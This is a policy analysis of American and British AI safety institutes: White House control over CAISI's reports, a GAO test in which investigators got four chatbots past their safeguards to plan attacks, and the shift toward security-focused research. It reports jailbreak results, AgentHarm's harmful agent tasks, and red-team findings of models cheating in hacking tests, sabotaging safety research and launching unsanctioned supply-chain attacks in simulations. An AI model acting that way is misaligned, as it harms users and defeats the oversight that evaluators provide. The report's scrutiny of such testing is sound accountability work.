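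David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, objected for a different reason, warning that overzealous testing could slow model releases no matter who was in charge of it.

OpenAI wanted CAISI to keep its power, and in early June it called for the centre to get more money and responsibilities. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the quality of CAISI's tests. OpenAI knew this work directly, since CAISI had found a serious vulnerability in ChatGPT Agent. It also had a commercial reason to support CAISI, because security officials might delay a release that CAISI could only comment on.

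The Commerce Department's public position is less clear. Lutnick gave CAISI its new name and purpose in 2025, and his reported invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross suggests he accepted shared control. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work.

In July Kratsios also told a House committee that CAISI needed more resources to recruit experts who could earn far more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting its usual appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Some supporters of the move to the White House hope it will bring more money.

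The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but the White House could still keep the results private unless Congress required publication.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that White House officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. But AI analysts told the Journal that companies might face delays if security officials judged their models risky. Both outcomes are possible, perhaps for different companies. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change without published reports.

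### What outsiders lose

A published assessment lets readers judge the test as well as the result. CAISI (2026) devoted 21 pages to GLM-5.2, gave margins of error for its main comparison, and described its methods in appendices. If CAISI had released only a sentence ranking the models, outsiders would not have known that only the American models had their filters on during the security tests.

Other researchers can also rerun a test if they have its questions and settings. If they get a different result, the cause may be an error, an unusual choice of attack or a change in the model. CAISI never released everything needed to rerun its tests, since it kept some benchmarks private. But even a description of the method lets another team build a similar test and check the conclusion.

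The loss is greatest for American models that companies have not yet released. Outsiders can still test Chinese open-weight models. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, and Anthropic got past the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Hardly anyone outside the institutes can test an American model before its release or with its safeguards removed, so outsiders could not produce the findings that the centre has withheld. The centre has continued to publish the kind of finding that outsiders could produce themselves.

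Companies can still describe the government's findings in their own publications, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found fewer because it has less money than UK AISI and less than a third of its staff, or whether it found some in classified tests that the companies could not mention.

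White House officials do not appear to have explained publicly what the halt is meant to protect. The only reason reported in June was that the executive order was still being put into effect, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. A report could help attackers, put off companies, or reveal classified knowledge that testers had used to check an answer about weapons. These risks are reasons to remove details or delay a report until the company has fixed the problem, but they do not justify withholding every assessment of an American model indefinitely.

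### The Government Accountability Office's test

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its own test of chatbot safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested it. GAO audits the executive branch for Congress, so it did not need White House approval. It tested the chatbots without telling their developers.

GAO chose the four most widely used American platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. In spring 2026, investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to get enough information for a plan.

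All four platforms resisted at some point, for instance by refusing requests. The investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience, then checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts. GAO judged the plans "largely viable" despite some errors, such as inaccurate maps, but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

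GAO's investigators had none of the special access that companies give the institutes, so their results cover the whole product as an ordinary user experiences it, including filters and account bans. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults. At least in these four cases, bans came too late to stop a determined user.

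The 12 hours are not comparable with UK AISI's jailbreak times, because the British experts were looking for a universal jailbreak, while GAO's investigators needed only enough answers for one plan.

Four tests are also too few to give a reliable success rate. If such attempts worked only half the time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of all four succeeding. GAO accepted Anthropic's objection that the results were not statistically significant and could not support a comparison between platforms.

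Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. This is the most important objection, because the danger depends on how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could already do. Measuring that would have required a second group working on the same plans without chatbots. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation. OpenAI similarly complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources.

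The tested models had successors by the time the report came out. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and generally safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Google and SpaceXAI also said they had improved their safeguards.

GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology audits, told Cybernews (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026) that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all. He thought keeping quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand".

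GAO's approach would suit many of CAISI's findings, because it warned the public without giving criminals the attacks. But customers still do not know which of the four chatbots is safest, and other researchers cannot repeat the tests. Even Anthropic had to ask for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A fuller private report to each company would provide that detail without making the public version more dangerous.

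Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing on AI risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that she has also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release.

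## Whether state money moved attack research toward national-security misuse

State money probably did little to move attack research toward national-security misuse. Official language shifted in that direction, but both institutes were already testing for biological and cyber dangers before they were renamed. In 2026 the British red team wrote mostly about models that misbehave without any attacker. Some researchers elsewhere concentrated on weapons and hacking, but stronger models and companies' choices about what to defend explain that better than grants do.

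### The cases compared

| Case | Who paid | Harms targeted | Access required | Who could read the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, 2024 | Gray Swan and UK AISI | Eleven kinds, from fraud to terrorism | Public models | Everyone, except for 30% of the tasks |
| Hijacking exercise, January 2025 | Both governments | Malicious programs, data theft, phishing | A public model | Everyone |
| Hijacking competitions, 2025 and 2026 | Companies and UK AISI | Many kinds, such as leaked patient records and hidden emails | Gray Swan's test environment | Everyone for the findings; sponsors and institutes for most attacks |
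| Tests inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The institutes and the companies | Mainly biological misuse and hijacking | Prototypes and helpful-only models | Companies and governments; the public got summaries |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | UK government | Four broad areas | Depends on the project | No public list of projects |
| Automated attack, February 2026 | UK AISI | Biological misuse | Accounts exempt from bans | Everyone for an outline; the code is private |
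| Tests of Chinese models, 2025 and 2026 | US government | Hacking, biological misuse, hijacking | Downloaded models | Everyone, though some benchmarks are private |

A study's funder is a poor predictor of its subject. British public money contributed to every case except the last, and the harms in those cases range from a missed contract deadline to biological weapons.

Researchers' access to models is a better guide to what they tested than whether they had state funding. Those who used models open to anyone mostly tested ordinary crime and everyday harm, while those with prototypes or accounts that couldn't be banned mostly tested biological misuse. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the main exception, since anyone can download those models. This pattern doesn't show that access narrowed the research, because someone who sets out to test defences against biological weapons will ask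 for special access to speed up the work. They will also have good reason to keep the results private.

### What the governments dropped from their language

When the UK government founded its institute in November 2023, it listed four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals could misuse, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government also promised tools for checking training data for bias.

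Fifteen months later the UK government dropped bias as a priority. It said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, its press release on the institute's new name, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though freedom of speech had not been one of the four priorities. The government also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

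Ministers were inconsistent about how new the focus on national security was. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament they "will continue to be" a driving principle. He had also said on the day of the renaming that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

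In its Challenge Fund call of March 2025, the government narrowed its wording more than the range of research it would fund. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it described the fund as covering areas critical to national security, "such as AI misuse", and did not mention bias. But the fund was also open to research on human oversight and alignment, where there may be no human attacker.

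The U.S. government changed how it described US AISI's work in two steps, and the larger change came before the institute was renamed. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce gave US AISI the job of developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and listed no national-security tasks. The law firm Akin Gump included mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

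By June 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's tests had an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security, according to slides presented by Elizabeth Kelly, then its director. (Her slides are in the same file as Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024).) Later that year, still under President Biden, the institute set up a taskforce with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other federal bodies. They planned joint red-teaming on subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

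The Trump administration therefore continued an existing emphasis in June 2025 when it told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre's new duties, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), do not include work on discrimination or AI-generated content. The main additions concern other countries and include assessing adversaries' AI systems and looking for backdoors in them.

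### What the institutes were already testing

A year before its renaming, the UK AI Safety Institute had already limited its misuse tests to chemical and biological capabilities and offensive hacking, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Kyle's statement on the renaming gave the same dangers as its first examples.

Government researchers had also tried jailbreaks before the Bletchley summit, working with the company Faculty AI. Basic prompting immediately got past a model's safeguards and produced help with a task that had both legitimate and harmful uses. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and the institute thought people with fairly little skill could manage them. Sometimes the safeguards did not react to a harmful request.

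The same publication contains a real study of bias. The researchers invented teenagers with different interests, sexes and family backgrounds, and had a model recommend a career to each, as a friend might. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

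The institute planned to follow this with research on how models affect people's minds and beliefs. None of the later titles in UK AISI's list of posts mentions bias, so the institute had apparently stopped working on it a year before the government announced the change, although unpublished work may have continued. Dropping bias also took little away from attack research, because the model gave its unequal advice in response to an ordinary user's question, without a jailbreak.

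The AI Security Institute continued other research on society after it was renamed. It has since published studies of how chatbots inform voters, how they persuade people and why they flatter them. The persuasion study had more than 76,000 participants, according to Beaumont. The institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

The Home Office had worked with the institute even before their partnership. Its officials advised on the private set of questions about crime that the institute put to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before the institute had a criminal misuse team.

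One U.S. web page shows how a new name can make old work look like a new policy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), which describes a hijacking exercise with AgentDojo, first appeared on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office, and credited US AISI's staff. NIST updated the page on 19 December 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* now credits CAISI, which did not exist when the staff ran the experiment, and also uses the British partner's new name.

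The model, tasks and results are the same in both versions, including the rise from 11% to 81% under new attacks. One chart is still labelled "AISI Attack Success Rate". The old institute had chosen to add malicious programs, data theft and phishing to AgentDojo, and had already called them "priority security risks". Someone who knew only the current page could easily mistake the exercise for an example of CAISI's focus on security.

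The choice of models and the control over publication changed in the American work, but CAISI's reports on Chinese models largely covered harms that its predecessor had tested in American models.

### Fourteen posts by the British red team

AISI's page for its Red Team listed 14 posts in late November 2026. They can be sorted by who causes the harm, using their titles and one-line summaries:

| Date of post | Misuse by people, and safeguards against it | Poisoned training data | Models' own misbehaviour, or its monitoring |
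|---|---|---|---|
| February to September 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| April to November 2026 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The red team's recent posts have moved away from misuse, the opposite of what we would expect if the new name had pushed the team toward it. The last post about a jailbreak covers the automated attack of February 2026. Four of the six posts since then cover whether models would sabotage safety research, what circumstances make them act against users' intentions, how they cheat in tests, and unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations. The other two cover the monitors meant to catch such behaviour.

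This counts against the simple thesis but does not show that the institute has stopped looking for jailbreaks. The red team has separate groups for misuse, alignment and control, and the last two may have begun to publish more. Jailbreak results also appear elsewhere or remain private. For example, OpenAI reported the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in its own system card, and no Red Team post covers it.

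The page has other gaps. In October 2026 the institute tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models works as a safeguard, but it filed the post under "Chem-Bio" instead of "Red Team". AgentHarm has no post anywhere in the institute's list. Only one of the 14 posts came out before the renaming, and only ten days before, so the page offers almost nothing to compare the later posts with.

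The later posts often still concern national security. GPT-6 Astra's simulated misbehaviour consisted of supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others rely on. The institute found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. In these cases the danger is still a cyber-attack, but by the model instead of its user. Kyle (2025) had warned in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that future risks might come "from the models themselves".

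The institute's full list of posts does show a turn toward hacking. Up to October 2026, ten titles contain the word "cyber", and all ten date from 2026. Most of these posts report how well models can hack, and few are about the models' safeguards. They began to appear about a year after the renaming, when models had become much better at hacking. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability.

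### AgentHarm and the wider field

Ideally, a test of whether the institutes changed the wider field would compare the harms that many researchers studied before and after 2025. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a useful early example because UK AISI helped to make it and it covers many harms. It contains 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, expanded to 440 by varying the amount of detail and the hints in each. The 110 tasks include ten in each of 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. There is no category for biological or chemical weapons.

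In one of the fraud tasks, the agent has to find someone who forges passports and order one by email. The tools are simulated, so no real email is sent. Fixed checks test whether the agent took the right steps in the right order, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email really asks for a passport. An agent therefore has to do the task competently to get a high score, and it loses marks if it agrees to help but contacts the wrong person.

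Many models complied without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the requests and scored 82.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but a simple jailbreak template raised its score to 68.7%. On the tasks it did not refuse, the jailbroken Claude scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on harmless versions, so the jailbreak did not noticeably reduce its competence.

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed AgentHarm to cover many types of harm because refusals varied with the type, and they thought a test of one subject might miss weaknesses in others. Other tests of agents covered single subjects such as hacking in more depth, but had only about 10 to 30 tasks each. AgentHarm has less depth, with only ten basic tasks per subject, too few to show much about copyright or terrorism separately.

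Much of the later work covers a narrower range of misuse. The automated attack of February 2026 targeted safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic's study of jailbroken models' abilities used biology questions. FAR.AI's leaderboard covered only weapons and hacking, leaving out most of AgentHarm's categories.

These few well-known projects are only weak evidence of a shift across the whole field. AgentHarm is also a misleading starting point, because the institute was already doing both broad and narrow research that year. It helped write tasks about harassment and copyright while privately testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also kept supporting broad work after the renaming. Three weeks later, it was helping to fund the first hijacking competition, which included many everyday harms, and in 2026 it published a method for measuring how much AI models help with fraud.

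### Stronger models, company defences and private money

The most convincing alternative explanation is that models became more capable. A jailbreak for biological weapons matters little if the model knows no biology. The UK AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models released between 2021 and 2023, and their accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. In his letter, Kyle cited a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. Growing capability also fits the timing of the posts on hacking better than the new name, which doesn't fit it. It also helps explain the posts on misbehaviour, because an agent that could barely finish a task in 2024 had little chance of carrying out an attack of its own.

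The companies' decisions about what to defend also influenced which kinds of misuse researchers studied. Several developers had frameworks stating which abilities would require stronger safeguards, and they worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking. The model that Davies described, for example, was far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. Researchers who want to test the strongest classifiers must try to obtain the kind of content those classifiers block. If OpenAI and Anthropic had built their best classifiers to stop fraud, the automated attack of 2026 would probably have been about fraud.

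The institutes may have had some influence on those decisions. In September 2024 UK AISI announced an invitation-only conference for AI companies and researchers to speed up the design of such frameworks. In February 2025, four days before the renaming, it published papers on how developers could put their frameworks into practice. But this work was advice, and it began before the renaming. It is hard to tell how much the companies would have done without it, since they could see that their models were improving at biology.

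The case that private funders moved attack research toward national-security misuse is weaker. They pay for related research, but Coefficient Giving's grant to two Oxford researchers was for general robustness, and its description does not favour weapons over other harms. Private money may have increased the amount of research without changing its topics.

British grants were also probably too small to have much effect. The Challenge Fund may have spent only about £420,000 on attacks. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into its own testing campaigns in 2025, which at an assumed £84 an hour would cost about the same, and that was one company testing a few products. The institutes' staff and their access to unfinished safeguards probably had far more influence than their grants.

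A proper test would compare researchers who won Challenge Fund grants with similar applicants who did not. If the winners moved from studying harassment or fraud to studying biology and hacking while the others did not, that would be good evidence that the grants caused the shift. Nobody outside the institute can make this comparison until it publishes the names of the winners and the subjects of the unsuccessful applications.

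### The argument over the security framing

One objection to the British renaming was that the institute would neglect harms unrelated to national security. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* welcomed action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. He also wanted attention to inequality, jobs and the environment, and pointed out that the government had previously promised that the institute would tackle a wider range of harms.

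This objection is strongest when we compare how often each harm occurs. Biased advice could affect thousands of teenagers every day without anyone attacking a model, whereas a successful biological attack with AI help may never happen. The usual reply is that one such attack could kill a great many people. That justifies spending a large share of the budget on weapons risks, but it doesn't show that research on bias should get no funding.

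Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, worried instead that the institute would do security badly. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. She argued that governments were preparing to use advanced models in defence even though attackers could exploit the models' weaknesses or extract sensitive training data. She warned that superficial tests might lead to official approval of models before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships.

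Her concern about independence was well founded. The press release that announced the new name also announced a partnership between the British government and Anthropic, and quoted the company's chief executive. Seven months later, the public learned about weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards mainly from Anthropic. There is less evidence that the tests were superficial, since they led to repairs and a redesign.

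In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn in the United States from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. Later events support him on accountability, because the White House took control of what the centre published. He is less convincing about competition, since the Biden administration had also presented its testing taskforce as a way to maintain American leadership in AI. By contrast, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. His view has held up fairly well as a description of what the centre tested.

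Kyle's letter contains the best official defence of the British change. He argued that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks and that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias. His department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, for example, supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. He also claimed that the public expected this focus from the institute, but gave no evidence.

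The division of labour makes sense for some research. Testing whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work requires secret knowledge, but a university could repeat the career study with a public chatbot and a list of invented teenagers. However, the university would lack the institute's access to unreleased models, so it could discover that a new model steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy only after they had started using it.
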